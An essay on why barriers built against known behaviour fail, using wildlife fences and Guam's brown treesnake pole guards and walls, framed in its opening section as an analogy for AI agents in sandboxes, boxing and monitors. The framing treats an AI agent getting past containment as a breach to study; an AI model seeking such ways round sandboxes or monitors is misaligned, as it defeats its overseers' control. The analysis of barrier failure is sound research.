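# How barriers built against known behaviour fail against new ways round them: evidence from wildlife barriers and AI test environments

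## What a barrier is designed against

Conservation managers use barriers to keep animals away from places where they do harm. Fences round reserves stop foxes, cats and rats, and smooth cylinders on poles stop climbing animals from reaching nest boxes. Wire cages protect nests on beaches, and an electric field across a canal can turn back fish. Australia's first large fences against rabbits date from the 1860s and 1870s, according to *Cost Effective Feral Animal Exclusion Fencing for Areas of High Conservation Value* (Long and Robley, 2004), a review for the Australian government.

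AI developers now have a related problem. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps on its own, using tools such as a computer. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment intended to be sealed off from everything outside. Boxing is the general practice of restricting an AI system's channels to the outside world so that it cannot act there. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that watches for breaches or for behaviour that leads to them.

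A barrier is anything people build to keep an animal or an AI agent in or out of a space, and a breach is one instance of an animal or agent getting past a barrier meant to stop it. Builders can only design from what they know about the animal or agent. How often does a barrier fail because the animal or agent did something nobody had recorded, and how often for more ordinary reasons, such as a hole in the mesh?

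### The designer's list

Designers usually list what the target can do (climb, jump, dig, squeeze, swim), find out how far it can do each, and build a little beyond that. Day and MacGibbon (2007), in *Multiple-Species Exclusion Fencing and Technology for Mainland Sites*, describe this method in detail for fences in New Zealand, Hawaii and Mauritius. Both worked for Xcluder, the company that sells the resulting fences, so their measurements deserve somewhat more trust than their verdict on the product. They put wild-caught animals into pens walled with the fence on trial and filmed them pushing, digging, climbing, jumping and chewing. Some animals were left alone in the pen for up to three weeks. Others shared it with a handler, which gave them a much stronger reason to escape.

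Designers based the barriers' dimensions on these measurements. The narrowest hole that any mouse got through was 7.1 mm wide, so the mesh openings are no more than 6 mm wide in one direction. Cats jumped as high as 1.8 m from the ground, so one of the designs is 2 m tall, with a rolled metal hood jutting out from the top to stop climbing animals.

Each of these dimensions includes a margin, so a 6 mm mesh will probably still stop a mouse slightly slimmer than any in the trials. But no margin on the mesh or the height helps against a way past the fence that is missing from the list.

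Most lists of the behaviours a barrier must stop have had little testing. Long and Robley surveyed the managers of 20 Australian fences, which had 22 designs in total. The managers had consulted other people in the field for 68% of the designs, and nobody could say where another 27% came from. Experimental trials informed 5%, which is one fence. The others followed past experience, and their owners learned how well they worked after putting them up.

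Trials help, but they record only what the tested animals did while the trial ran. Day and MacGibbon tested 220 mice but only six stoats, and only two of the stoats faced the 2 m fence with the hood. Neither got out, but a test of two animals puts only a very loose upper bound on the escape rate. The length of a trial also matters, because many of the animals learned. They would repeat one method until they seemed satisfied that it failed, then change it and try again. Macaques in Mauritius that had learned to cross substandard fences then helped the rest of their troop across.

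A designer also cannot predict how an animal will move from its body form alone, because new behaviour can create new capacities. *Lasso locomotion expands the climbing repertoire of snakes* (Savidge, Seibert and colleagues, 2021) makes this point and describes a previously unknown way that brown treesnakes climb wide poles.

### Documented and undocumented behaviour

Documented behaviour is behaviour that somebody had recorded in the species, or in the kind of agent, before the barrier was designed. All other behaviour is undocumented. The cutoff date is the most important part of these definitions, because almost any trick looks foreseeable once somebody has seen it.

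Patent examiners face the same difficulty in deciding whether an invention was obvious. The European Patent Office's *Inventive step*, a chapter of the guidelines for its examiners, warns that once a new idea exists, it can often be reached from known things by a series of apparently easy steps. Examiners must instead consider what was available to a skilled person before the invention. The equivalent for a barrier is to look for the behaviour in publications and field records that existed on the design date.

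Biologists who study innovation in animals use a similar test. In *Animal and human innovation*, Reader, Morand-Ferron and Flynn (2016) treat an innovation as a new or modified learned behaviour "not previously found in the population". They concede that this wording leaves room for interpretation and bias. *Eureka!*, an article on innovation for developmental psychologists, adds that the definition creates an expectation of long-term monitoring, because researchers can't say that a behaviour has just begun unless somebody was watching beforehand.

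The published record is a workable substitute for that watching. Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, used a database of more than 3,800 published observations of birds taking new foods or using new feeding techniques. Its compilers had searched 204 ornithology journals from 1960 to 2018 for reports with wording such as "first description" or "not noted before". Anyone can repeat a search like that for a given date, but it cannot distinguish a new behaviour from one that nobody had written down. Of the 8,645 species in the data, 7,397 had no innovation on record, and some of those may have had few observers. Animals may therefore have been doing something "undocumented" long before anyone reported it.

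Some cases need a ruling:

- A behaviour on record that the designer overlooked counts as documented. The failure is one of homework.
- The same behaviour at a greater magnitude, such as a higher jump, also counts as documented.
- A new combination of familiar acts counts as undocumented if nobody had recorded the combination. Day and MacGibbon saw stoats, possums and cats get past a 600 mm band of smooth steel at right-angled corners by jumping back and across to the top of the opposite sheet. Jumping was on everybody's list. For a designer working before anyone had reported the jump across a corner, that move was undocumented, and afterwards it was not.

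Wang and Liu's main result suggests that gaps in the record may matter. They compared 247 bird species introduced to new regions. Species with more recorded innovations established themselves more often, and of the factors analysed, only the size of the founding population mattered more. This is a correlation, and Wang and Liu say that the evidence comes mainly from birds. But many conservation barriers are built to stop introduced species, and if the pattern extends to mammals and snakes, introduced species are the ones most likely to behave in ways no one has recorded.

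### Five causes of failure

Rodda, Fritts and colleagues worked on snake barriers for the Pacific island of Guam for more than a decade. They attributed breaches to poor design, faulty construction or inadequate maintenance. The first three causes below refine that classification, and the last two cover failures it leaves out.

1. Undocumented behaviour. The target gets past in a way that nobody had recorded at the time of design.
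2. Known behaviour beyond the design limit. An individual does something familiar, only further or higher than the design allows for, often because it is unusually large or strong.
3. A defect of building, upkeep or setup. The barrier as it stands differs from the barrier on the plan, or stands in the wrong place. Faulty and open gates belong here.
4. Passage with traffic. The barrier has to let something through, and the target goes through with it.
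5. Displaced loss. The barrier holds, but the harm it should prevent happens somewhere else or in another form.

"Deficient design" is split into two causes because the remedies differ. A designer can deal with a longer reach by building a bigger barrier, but a bigger barrier may not stop a method that nobody has thought of. Construction and maintenance are combined into one cause because the design is not at fault in either. If a designer overlooked a documented behaviour entirely, the failure is classed as known behaviour beyond the design limit, because the limit for that behaviour was effectively zero.

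A barrier's design has to account for its site. Foxes can jump about 1.8 m, but Long and Robley report that one at a reserve in Victoria jumped from a standstill to the top of a 2.1 m fence post. The fox was standing on a slope above the fence, so it could reach the top with an ordinary jump.

Gates are hard to classify. If someone leaves a gate open, or wheel ruts open a gap beneath it, the failure is a defect. If an animal slips in beside an authorised vehicle, the failure is passage with traffic and needs a different remedy, such as a double gate that works like an airlock. Researchers also tend not to test gates. Rodda and colleagues left them out of their laboratory and field trials because realistic results depend on the details of each site, so a good trial result for a fence design is not evidence that its gate works.

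A fence may also need to let some animals through. Some Australian fences have heavy gates, hinged at the top, that a wombat can push open but a weaker animal supposedly cannot. Long and Robley note that nobody knows how heavy such a gate must be to keep out a fox.

Rodda and colleagues mention a case close to displaced loss, in which a cat can use a snake fence to help it catch flightless birds. The fence may still stop every snake, and a count of breaches would not include the dead birds.

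The opposite error is to count a breach that never happened. An incursion is the presence of an excluded animal inside a protected area, however it got there. Rodda and colleagues give three explanations for a snake inside a snake-proof fence, and only the first is a failure of the barrier: the snake breached the fence, it grew up inside, or it was already there as an adult and had avoided the traps.

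### Physical limits and deterrence

Some barriers are physically impossible for the target to cross, while others can be crossed but deter it by making crossing unpleasant. Electric fences are the standard example of deterrence, and Day and MacGibbon call them psychological barriers.

In their trials, an electric fence with two sets of live wires held all the rabbits, hares, hedgehogs, ferrets and Norway rats, but there were only two to six of each, and none climbed persistently enough to test the wires. Among the animals that did climb, 12 of 13 cats and 12 of 25 possums crossed, one of the possums after 42 shocks. Three of four stoats ran through the wires in the interval of about a second between pulses, without getting a shock. The fourth got a shock and did not cross afterwards. Two designs that relied on smooth steel, mesh and, in one case, unstable netting held every animal in the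 trials.

Deterrence can also wear off. Long and Robley describe a Scottish trial by the ecologist I. J. Patterson, who ran a low electric fence across a peninsula to protect nesting terns and ducks from foxes. He saw no fox cross it in the first season, but foxes breached it in 7% of encounters in the second season and 25% in the third. Long and Robley also quote another researcher, J. McCutchan, who thought that electric fences should work on animals intelligent enough to remember the shock but not enough to work out how to avoid it.

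The distinction is less clear in a real fence. Day and MacGibbon's fences have a skirt of mesh that runs outward from the base, just under the soil, for at least 300 mm. Rabbits can dig under its outer edge, but none did, even after three weeks, because they dug close to the fence and gave up when they hit wire. The skirt works because the animals' habits keep them from finding the edge. When a log lay along the edge, rats dug against the log, got under the mesh by accident and soon escaped. A small change in behaviour is enough to defeat a part like this, so it deserves more suspicion than a sheet of steel wider than any stoat can jump. The steel also relies on an assumption, that animals have no better way of climbing or jumping than those somebody has measured.

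### Failures out of what?

In Long and Robley's survey, 80% of the fences had recorded breaches. This figure is a poor measure of how well the fences worked, because it doesn't account for their length, which ranged from 2 to 50 km, or for how often they were breached. A fence that one fox crossed in a decade counts the same as one that a fox crossed every week. A failure rate needs a denominator, such as kilometres of fence or years in use. The other 20% may also have had breaches that nobody recorded, because only 42% of the sites monitored the enclosed area systematically.

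Engineers distinguish two measures of failure. Idaho National Laboratory, a US centre for nuclear research, defines a failure on demand as the failure of a standby system when it is needed, which has a probability per demand. A failure rate, λ, is measured per unit of time, so the expected number of failures over a short period Δt is about λΔt. The exposure time is the period in which a failure could have happened, and its units need to be stated. For a barrier, each attempt to cross is a demand, and a natural unit of exposure is the barrier-year, which is one barrier standing for one year.

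If animals make *a* attempts a year and each succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of breaches a year is *a* × *p*. A fence that stops 99% of attempts therefore lets through five animals a year on average if there are 500 attempts. The chance of at least one breach in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for the same fence reaches 63% after 100 attempts. This formula holds only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Patterson's foxes suggest otherwise, so when an animal learns, its early attempts can make a barrier look better than it is.

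A barrier's failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per animal. If ten possums make ten attempts each and one possum gets over once, the barrier has failed in 1% of attempts and against 10% of possums. The second figure is more useful where a single predator can destroy a colony.

Researchers can calculate the share of breaches that came from undocumented behaviour only from breaches with a known cause, so the figure leaves out any breach that nobody noticed or could explain. Those missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. A fallen tree leaves a gap that staff can find the next morning, while an animal that has found a new way over an intact fence may leave no mark.

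## Treesnakes and the pole guard on Guam

In 2016 an infrared camera on Guam filmed a brown treesnake getting past an intact steel guard. The snake climbed the smooth metal by a method that no biologist had described, although biologists had studied the species closely for decades.

Brown treesnakes, which come from northern Australia, New Guinea and parts of Melanesia, reached Guam in cargo after the Second World War. Ten of the island's twelve remaining native forest bird species then disappeared, according to Kastner's doctoral dissertation, *Ecology and conservation of the Såli (Micronesian Starling, Aplonis opaca)* (2024). One of the two survivors is the Micronesian starling, which nests in cavities and spreads the seeds of forest trees. *A review of the ecology and conservation biology of Såli* (Nguyen, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 50 to 100 starlings remained on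 the main island in the early 1990s, nearly all of them in or beside Andersen Air Force Base.

In November 2015, researchers and Navy scientists put starling nest boxes on utility poles on the base, according to the Saipan Tribune's *US Navy works to revive starlings in Guam*. Starlings nested successfully on the larger round poles, but Julie Savidge, the Colorado State University ecologist who led the nest-box research, told Gizmodo that such poles are found only in some areas. Her team wanted to know whether a guard would make boxes on thin metal poles safe too.

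### A guard borrowed from other predators

The guard was a stovepipe baffle. A baffle is a smooth cylinder or cone fixed round a pole, and this one was a steel pipe 3 feet (91 cm) tall and 8 inches (20 cm) across. Birdwatchers in the United States already used similar pipes to keep other snakes and raccoons away from bird boxes in their yards.

The stovepipe guard's reputation rested mostly on its users' experience. Bailey (2017), in *Predator Guards Carry Their Weight*, notes that almost no studies had tested guards of any kind. She and her colleague D. N. Bonter then tested them using 24,114 nest records that volunteers in the United States and Canada had submitted from 2014 to 2016. Nest success was 6.7% higher in boxes with guards. The increase was 15.7% for Carolina wrens, but there was no measurable increase for western bluebirds. Stovepipes, cone baffles and blocks that lengthen the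 entrance hole worked about equally well, and the Noel guard, a wire cage around the entrance, did somewhat worse. Boxes with more than one guard did better on average than those with one.

Bailey and Bonter left out nests that failed because eggs didn't hatch or chicks starved, so the gain should mostly reflect predators. But the volunteers decided whether to fit a guard. People who fit guards may also choose safer sites, or they may fit them because predators have already found the box. These two habits would bias the result in opposite directions. The 6.7% doesn't measure the share of predators that a guard turns back, and Bailey told a reader that she had never seen a study of that share.

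Pole guards do seem to help against the usual North American predators, and what happened on Guam is no reason to take them down. But the evidence pools all predators across the continent, so it is a poor guide to how well the guards work against any particular snake.

### Four hours of failed attempts

Savidge and her colleague Thomas Seibert tested the baffle before relying on it. They stood a six-foot metal pole in a concrete pen, with the stovepipe round its top half and a cage of live mice on a platform above. The pen held 58 snakes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Invasive Brown Tree Snakes Stun Scientists With Amazing New Climbing Tactic*. Brown treesnakes are nocturnal, so a time-lapse camera ran overnight.

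Seibert and Martin Kastner, who wrote the dissertation, later watched the footage and saw snakes nosing round the bottom of the pipe and failing to climb it. "Initially, the baffle did work, for the most part," Seibert recalled in Colorado State University's *Scientists discover bizarre new mode of snake locomotion* (2021). After about four hours of video, one snake wrapped itself round the pipe in a loop and wriggled to the top. Seibert told National Geographic (2021) that "this wasn't something a snake was supposed to be able to do".

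If the two men had stopped watching after three hours, the guard would have appeared to work, even with a pen full of snakes and live bait in view.

It is harder to work out how many of the snakes could do it. Popular Science's *These snakes wiggle up smooth poles by turning their bodies into ‘lassoes’* reports that most snakes in the first trials failed, and that the team saw 15 snakes in all use the method, including one in the wild. In 2019 Seibert tested a different group, also of 15 snakes, on a narrower pipe, 6 inches (15.2 cm) across, and five climbed it. Subtracting those five and the wild snake from the 15 seen using the method leaves nine. If all nine lived in the 2016 pen, about 16% of the snakes there could get past the wider pipe, compared with 33% for the narrower one in 2019.

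Neither percentage is a failure rate per attempt. Dozens of snakes shared one pole, and some may never have tried to climb it, so a snake that stayed on the ground is poor evidence that the baffle works.

The wild snake showed that snakes can also use the method outside the pen. In 2017 biologists found three starlings dead in a nest box on top of a steel duct pipe, which they had thought too wide for the snake's usual way of climbing. A trap camera had recorded a snake looping itself round the pipe and reaching the top in just over 15 minutes. It killed two large nestlings and an adult, all too big for it to swallow. Such failures seem to be common. Kastner and his colleagues later tracked young starlings by radio and found that 48% of the snakes' attempts to swallow one failed. Even a fairly small snake that can climb the pole can therefore wipe out a nest without being able to eat the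 birds.

### One loop instead of two grips

For nearly a century, biologists had sorted all snake movement into four modes. In rectilinear movement, the snake creeps forward in a straight line. In lateral undulation, the familiar slither, it bends from side to side, and in sidewinding it also lifts its body off the ground. Concertina is the only mode in which the snake actively grips by friction, and snakes normally use it to climb smooth poles.

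A snake climbing a pole by concertina movement grips it in two places. It holds on with the rear of its body, extends the front upwards and takes a new grip there before releasing the lower one and drawing the rest of its body up. Savidge and colleagues explain that each grip takes a length of snake about equal to the pole's circumference. On a pole of diameter *d*, each grip therefore takes about π*d*, so a snake of length *L* has at most *L* − 2π*d* left to move with.

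The new method, which the team named lasso locomotion, needs one grip. The snake wraps its body round the pole in a single loop and crosses it over itself at least once, sometimes in a small knot. A snake of length *L* on a pole of diameter *d* has *L* − π*d* of its body left over. The crossing appears to lock the loop, and no snake climbed a large cylinder without it. Small sideways bends then form in the loop and travel towards the tail. Each bend moves part of the body up the pole and shifts the place where the snake grips, while the rest of the loop stays tight.

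The table applies these formulas to a snake 129 cm long, the length of one that the team filmed on the 15.2 cm pipe.

| Diameter of cylinder | Circumference | Left over with two grips | Left over with one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.2 cm | 47.8 cm | 33.5 cm | 81.2 cm |
| 20 cm | 62.8 cm | 3.3 cm | 66.2 cm |
| 70 cm | 219.9 cm | none | none |

On the 20 cm baffle, two grips would use 125.7 cm of the snake's body and leave almost none free to move forward, while one loop leaves more than half free. Most brown treesnakes on Guam are even shorter, three to four feet (91 to 122 cm) according to Scientific American's *Brown Tree Snakes Twist Themselves into ‘Lassos’ to Climb*, so they could not form two full grips. The baffle was therefore wide enough to stop a typical snake using the known climbing method.

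The arithmetic probably overstates how wide a cylinder a snake can climb by concertina, because it counts only the shortest grips that could work. *What Defines Different Modes of Snake Locomotion?* (Jayne, 2020) shows a python 197 cm long on an upright cylinder 9 cm across. Two minimal grips would take 57 cm of its body, but in one of its two ways of gripping, the python wrapped nearly its whole body round the cylinder. A concertina climber also needs spare body length to slide between its grips. This may be why Savidge and colleagues say the lasso more than doubles the diameter that a snake can climb, when halving the number of grips would only double it.

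Lasso climbing is slow. Five snakes averaged 0.40 cm per second within a cycle of movement, and at that speed a 91 cm baffle would take just under four minutes to climb. But the snakes slipped, breathed heavily and stopped often, sometimes for 10 to 15 minutes. Savidge told Smithsonian magazine that snakes take about two hours on average to climb ten feet. At that rate, the baffle would take about 36 minutes. The wild snake's time of 15 minutes falls between these two estimates.

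A taller pipe would therefore take a snake more time and effort, and some snakes might give up or fall. But height alone might not stop them, since a snake can rest in its loop partway up and has all night to climb. A wider pipe looks like the better defence, because for every extra centimetre of diameter the snake needs another 3.1 cm of its body to form the loop.

### What the team could have foreseen

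There were already some general signs that brown treesnakes might get past a pole guard. They can bridge wide gaps between branches and climb steep surfaces by pushing against projections 1 mm high. At times in the 1990s, they caused a power cut on Guam about every four days, according to Science News Explores' *Newfound technique allows some tree snakes to climb wide trees*. Snakes were clearly reaching the power lines, but no one could tell from the cuts how they got there. Savidge now thinks some may have lassoed the poles.

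In comments under Bailey's article, some keepers of bluebird boxes in the United States insist that 8-inch stovepipes don't stop rat snakes, and one of them had used the pipes for many years. Another describes rat snakes five to six feet long at a reserve in North Carolina. Snakes of that length would have 27 to 57 cm to spare after taking two grips on the pipe, so ordinary concertina movement might be enough to climb it. One comment describes a snake that held the pipe with the lower part of its body while the upper part moved on, which sounds more like concertina than a lasso.

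These are anecdotes posted after the Guam trial. If they are accurate, the pipe had been failing against long snakes for years because their known behaviour went beyond the pipe's design limit. A designer who had asked the right bluebird keepers in 2015 might have chosen a wider pipe, but nobody could have told the designer about the lasso.

Seibert sent video of the lasso to Bjorn Lardner, a herpetologist who studies brown treesnakes on Guam, and to Savidge, who had worked on the species for 30 years, but neither could work out how the snake was moving. In 2018 the team sent it to Bruce Jayne at the University of Cincinnati, who had studied snake locomotion for about four decades. He first thought the snake climbed like a utility worker leaning back on a belt, but that method requires feet. The mechanism became clear only after Seibert returned to Guam in 2019 with a sharper camera. Jayne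 also tried to get the brown treesnakes in his laboratory to climb a pole this way, and none would, so the baffle would have passed a test that used only those snakes.

Decades of research had covered the treesnake's diet, its spread and much of its climbing, but not how it performed on a wide, smooth pipe with food on top. Haldre Rogers, a biologist who works on Guam's bird losses, told Smithsonian magazine that nobody had spent much time watching the snakes climb cylinders. Smooth-barked trees are rare on Guam, so the snakes there had little occasion to use a lasso. Such trees are more common in the species' native range, and Jayne thinks it likely that snakes there climb them in the same way, so the behaviour may well be old, though nobody has reported it there.

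The lasso was therefore undocumented behaviour, and the clearest example among the barriers considered here. The pipe had no defect, the snakes were of ordinary size, and a literature search would have found no record of the behaviour. The designers could have known only that the guard was untested on this species. They therefore ran a trial, which is why the failure did little harm. Biologists moved boxes off poles no wider than the stovepipe, and the team showed the video to other treesnake researchers at their annual meeting in 2016.

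People outside that group learned of this later, and the formal description did not appear until January 2021. *Are Starlings the Key to Making Guam's Forests Sing Again?*, in Audubon's Winter 2018 issue, still described the boxes as hanging on poles "too slippery for the reptiles to scale". This was still a fair description of the big utility poles, but someone using the article to plan a nest-box project could have concluded that any slippery pole would keep snakes out.

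### What still stops the snake

A snake using a lasso has to reach all the way round what it is climbing. In Australia, brown treesnakes cannot climb the smooth-barked trees, more than 70 cm across, where colonies of starlings nest. One loop round such a trunk takes at least 220 cm of snake, and most snakes on Guam are far shorter. The largest reach about 10 feet (305 cm) and could encircle it, so strength or friction may limit them to narrower trunks than their length would allow. Large utility poles have also been hard for the snakes to climb, though Rogers calls them only "relatively impervious".

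A wide range of diameters between the 20 cm pipe that failed and the 70 cm trunk that holds has not been tested in published trials. The surface matters as well as the width, because a snake that finds small projections can climb without wrapping around anything. A snake cannot wrap around a flat wall, and walls with rolled hoods turned back between 99.1% and 100% of brown treesnakes in tests, according to *Surface material and snout vent length predict vertical scaling ability*.

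Savidge and Seibert's new guard for thin poles is a cone, narrow at the bottom and wide at the top. The cone baffles sold for garden nest boxes usually flare the other way. A snake that lassoes the lower end has to lengthen its loop as it climbs, which loosens the grip that holds it up. Squeezing harder should not help either, because a tight band round a cone tends to slip towards the narrow end, which here is at the bottom.

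This design targets the way the snakes climb, which makes it more promising than a slightly wider pipe. But it will work only if the team has understood that mechanism correctly and the snakes have no other way up. "Snakes cannot climb that," Seibert told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, which added in January 2021 that he had been right so far. The team does not appear to have since published a trial of the cone that reports the numbers of snakes and nights. Until it does, it is hard to tell whether the cone works better than the stovepipe, which also appeared to work for its first four hours.

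The boxes as a whole have done better than one guard's failure might suggest. Audubon reported that 589 young starlings had left them by the winter of 2018, and Nguyen and colleagues put the population on the main island that year at 1,435 to 1,475 birds. The boxes explain only part of that population, since the starlings also nest in street lamps and other structures that snakes struggle to reach. Savidge, Seibert and colleagues (2025), in *Micronesian Starling (Aplonis opaca) nesting data on Guam, 2015-2018*, recorded 340 nesting attempts in boxes and 53 in natural nests. They classed the supports as utility poles, coconut trees or other urban structures but did not identify which boxes were above a stovepipe, so their data can't be used to calculate that guard's failure rate.

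Even a perfect guard protects the birds only until they leave the box. Most starling nest sites on Guam are fairly safe from snakes, but Kastner cites death rates of roughly 75 to 95% among fledglings, mainly from snakes and cats. The loss is displaced, because predators take the young birds a few days later in the trees. Pollock, Savidge and colleagues (2019), in *Pervasive impacts of invasive brown treesnakes drive low fledgling survival*, recommend putting boxes farther from the forest and controlling predators in built-up areas. Kastner later found that fledglings survived better when their nests were farther from the forest. However, snake control in the starlings' remaining habitat did not measurably improve fledgling survival.

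## Treesnake walls on Guam: laboratory tests and field results

A snake-proof wall round a patch of forest might protect young starlings after they leave the nest box. Biologists have built such walls on Guam since the 1990s. One design stopped 99% of escape attempts in the laboratory, yet snakes got into a 23-hectare reserve that relied on it.

The biologist E. W. Campbell built the first walls around two one-hectare plots, removed the snakes and monitored their prey. Lizard numbers roughly doubled within a year, but the plots had no birds left to recover. Campbell also ran into problems with rats and typhoons. Rats gnaw through walls made of material they can chew, especially where a wall cuts across their home range. Guam had 15 typhoons during the 1990s, about half of them with sustained winds above 150 km/h.

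### Three stages of testing

Rodda, Campbell and colleagues put each new barrier design through up to three tests. First they build a door-sized panel of the design into the wall of a laboratory chamber. Snakes try to get out in complete darkness while an infrared camera records how any escape happens. If the panel passes, the team confines snakes in a small eight-sided enclosure built entirely to the same design. If few or none escape, the team builds a large outdoor enclosure and stocks it densely with snakes.

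A single panel has few joints. The enclosure stage adds corners and seams all the way round and gives a snake time to find the weakest of them, and the outdoor stage adds weather. But the film from the first stage is probably the best protection against undocumented behaviour, because a count of escapes would not show how the snakes escaped. The pole trial that revealed lasso climbing used much the same arrangement.

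In all three stages, however, the researchers build the barrier to their own standard, and a trial is short compared with the decades a reserve's wall must last.

Four kinds of wall came through the tests:

- Temporary barriers intercept snakes around cargo. The team doesn't consider them suitable for protecting endangered species.
- Bulge barriers are ordinary chain-link fences with a projecting bulge added. They cost little at first, but strong typhoons can damage them.
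- Vinyl barriers use a material made for seawalls. They are tough, but the team worried that their surface might roughen in Guam's climate and give snakes a grip.
- Masonry barriers, in the version the team preferred, are made of moulded, pre-stressed concrete. They repelled every snake, and neither rats nor typhoons damage them.

The concrete wall cost about $300 a metre. That is $6 per metre per year over an assumed life of 50 years, but the owner has to pay the whole sum at the start. The boundary of a 23-hectare reserve is at least about 1.7 km, the circumference of a circle of that area, so a concrete wall would have cost at least $510,000. Rodda and colleagues say the bulge barrier appeals to administrators because its initial cost is low.

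### The same barrier, built well and badly

Brown treesnakes climb ordinary chain-link fences so readily that *Implications of brown tree snake captures from fences* discusses searching fences as a way to control the snakes. On fences with a horizontal bar along the top, 92% of the captured snakes were on the bar, the barbed wire above it or the top third of the mesh.

*Protection and Preservation of Natural Resources Continue* (Landers, 2023) describes a fence on Guam with a bulge about four feet (1.2 m) above the ground, meant to interrupt a snake's climb. To get round it, a snake has to hang about two-thirds of its weight upside down, and the manager of the military's treesnake programme explains that its tail can't support that.

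In laboratory tests published in 1998, the team tried a carefully built bulge barrier and a deliberately poor one. The careful version stopped 99% of 344 escape attempts, so between two and five succeeded. Every snake that escaped was more than 2.2 m long and could reach over the bulge from the ground. Reaching was a known behaviour, but these snakes were longer than the barrier was designed to stop. The team could accept that limit because fewer than 1% of Guam's treesnakes grow so long, and all of those are male, so they could not start a new population by themselves.

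To make the poor version, the team added a flat piece of hardware cloth (a stiff wire mesh) to the base. Its cut ends gave the snakes many tiny edges to climb, like the seams of a badly made barrier. Given enough time, 74% of ordinary-sized snakes (those under 1.5 m) escaped.

These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 99% refers to attempts and the 26% to snakes. If a barrier stops 95% of attempts and each snake makes 26 independent attempts, only about 26% of the snakes will still be inside at the end. The poor version may therefore have stopped most attempts too. The outcomes for ordinary-sized snakes are a safer comparison. None escaped from the careful version, while about three-quarters escaped from the poor one. This sensitivity to workmanship is one reason Rodda and colleagues recommend against bulge barriers for nature reserves.

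### Seven marked snakes

The reserve, known by its military name, Area 50, is a patch of forest on Andersen Air Force Base. Guam's wildlife agency ran the project with technical help and money from several federal agencies. Trapping began before the bulge barrier went up in 1997. In 1998, with some snakes still inside, the agency released 16 Guam rails, nearly flightless birds that were by then extinct everywhere else on the island. The rails survived for an average of 198 days, and five were still alive when the reporting period ended after 318 days.

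After the barrier was complete, researchers also released 78 marked snakes outside it. Trappers later caught seven of them inside, or 9%.

The 9% of snakes that got in at Area 50 can't be compared directly with the 1% of attempts that succeeded in the laboratory, because nobody knows how many attempts each snake made. Some may have tried the fence dozens of times, and others may never have touched it. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, about 9% of the snakes would get in after nine attempts each, so on the percentages alone, the barrier at Area 50 could have been as good as the one in the laboratory.

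The snakes' sizes make that unlikely. Only snakes longer than 2.2 m got past the careful laboratory version, and a typical group of 78 would contain fewer than one that long. Unless the researchers released a very unusual sample, most of the seven got in through some weakness that the laboratory version did not have.

The 9% is also a minimum. It counts only snakes caught inside, so it misses any that got in and then died, left or avoided the traps. The traps work well by the standards of snake trapping, but on an average night they catch only about 12.5% of the snakes present. If some of the 78 never reached the fence, the share of the others that got past it was higher still.

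### Where they could have got in

Rodda and colleagues suspected several weak points. The workmanship at Area 50 fell short of their laboratory standard, and they guessed that its true breach rate lay somewhere in the very wide range between the results for the careful and poor versions. Upkeep had also been irregular. Plants grew on and through the fence, and corroded parts sometimes stayed in place too long. Staff occasionally left praying mantis egg cases on the fence, and even these gave a climbing snake something to push against.

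The gate was correctly placed as far as possible from any tree. But a gate's main defence is to deflect snakes travelling towards it, and this one had no deflectors. Any snake that reached it could pass through easily.

All of these are defects of building, upkeep or setup, and the team already knew how brown treesnakes exploit them, so explaining the breaches did not require a new way of climbing. Lasso climbing would not have helped on the flat mesh. However, the team inferred these causes from the state of the fence and could not tell how many breaches each suspected cause accounted for. No camera filmed the seven snakes on their way in, so an undocumented method can't be ruled out.

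The length of the fence made each of these weaknesses more serious. In the laboratory, the careful version was well made wherever a snake tried to climb it. If only 1% of the 1.7 km fence had bad seams, 17 m would be easy to climb, and a snake following the fence could eventually reach a bad seam. Average quality is a poor measure of such a barrier, since a snake needs only one bad place. A snake that got past the bulge met no further obstacle, and Rodda and colleagues complain that "there is no depth to the defence".

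### Newcomers or residents?

After four years of almost continuous trapping, staff at Area 50 were still catching as many as seven snakes a week. Many snakes seem to have been getting past the barrier, because if traps catch 12.5% of the snakes each night and every snake is equally easy to catch, fewer than 2% of the original snakes should be left after 30 nights.

The seven marked snakes prove that some had got in, but Rodda and colleagues questioned whether newcomers made up most of the catch, and even how anyone could find out. The obvious experiment would be to release marked snakes inside and see how long they lasted, but nobody could do that in a reserve meant to protect birds from snakes.

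One possibility is that young snakes were growing up inside. Brown treesnakes hatch at about 300 mm, measured without the tail. The team pooled trapping records for 942 snakes and found none shorter than about 600 mm. The chance of capture rose steeply from there to 900 mm. Campbell had dealt with small snakes in his one-hectare plots by searching for them by eye, which is slow work. The managers of Area 50 instead waited for them to grow large enough to trap. Well-fed captive snakes take about a year to reach that size, but nobody knew how long wild snakes took. Snakes also mature at about the size that is easiest to trap, so some may breed before anyone catches them.

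Adults may have avoided the traps too. The traps use food as a lure, and prey tends to multiply where snakes are scarce, as the lizards did in Campbell's plots, so a snake inside a good fence has plenty to eat without entering a trap. Breeding snakes may also ignore the lure, because males in breeding condition and pregnant females generally stop eating. A working fence could therefore make trapping less effective, and the snakes left inside would look like evidence that snakes were getting past the fence.

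Later experience makes this explanation more plausible. *Guam, USGS Closed Population (NWFN), an experimental eradication of brown treesnakes* (Nafus, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes six years of snake removal in a five-hectare enclosure on the same air base. The US Geological Survey (USGS) team used poisoned bait dropped from the air, live traps and capture by hand. USGS's *A citizen science program for brown treesnake removal and native species recovery* reports success in removing the snakes from areas of up to one hectare and in drastically reducing their numbers in areas of up to five. No one has eradicated an established invasive snake over a large area, according to The Applied Ecologist's *Adaptive Resource Management* (2024). Area 50 was more than four times the size of the USGS enclosure and its managers relied mainly on traps, so they might have had to keep catching snakes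 for years even with a perfect fence.

The seven marked snakes had certainly started outside, so they are better evidence about the fence than all the unmarked snakes the trappers caught.

### A mesh with a hood above it

About two decades later, *Surface material and snout-vent length predict vertical scaling ability in brown treesnakes* (Hileman, Bradke and colleagues, 2021) reported tests of a barrier with more than one line of defence. The team wanted a single fence that would stop several invasive species, because Guam's existing snake barriers did little against cats, rodents, shrews or monitor lizards. They started with materials already known to stop cats, rodents and hoofed animals, and fitted a rolled hood above three kinds of mesh. They then tested the combinations on brown treesnakes, and the hood on black rats as well.

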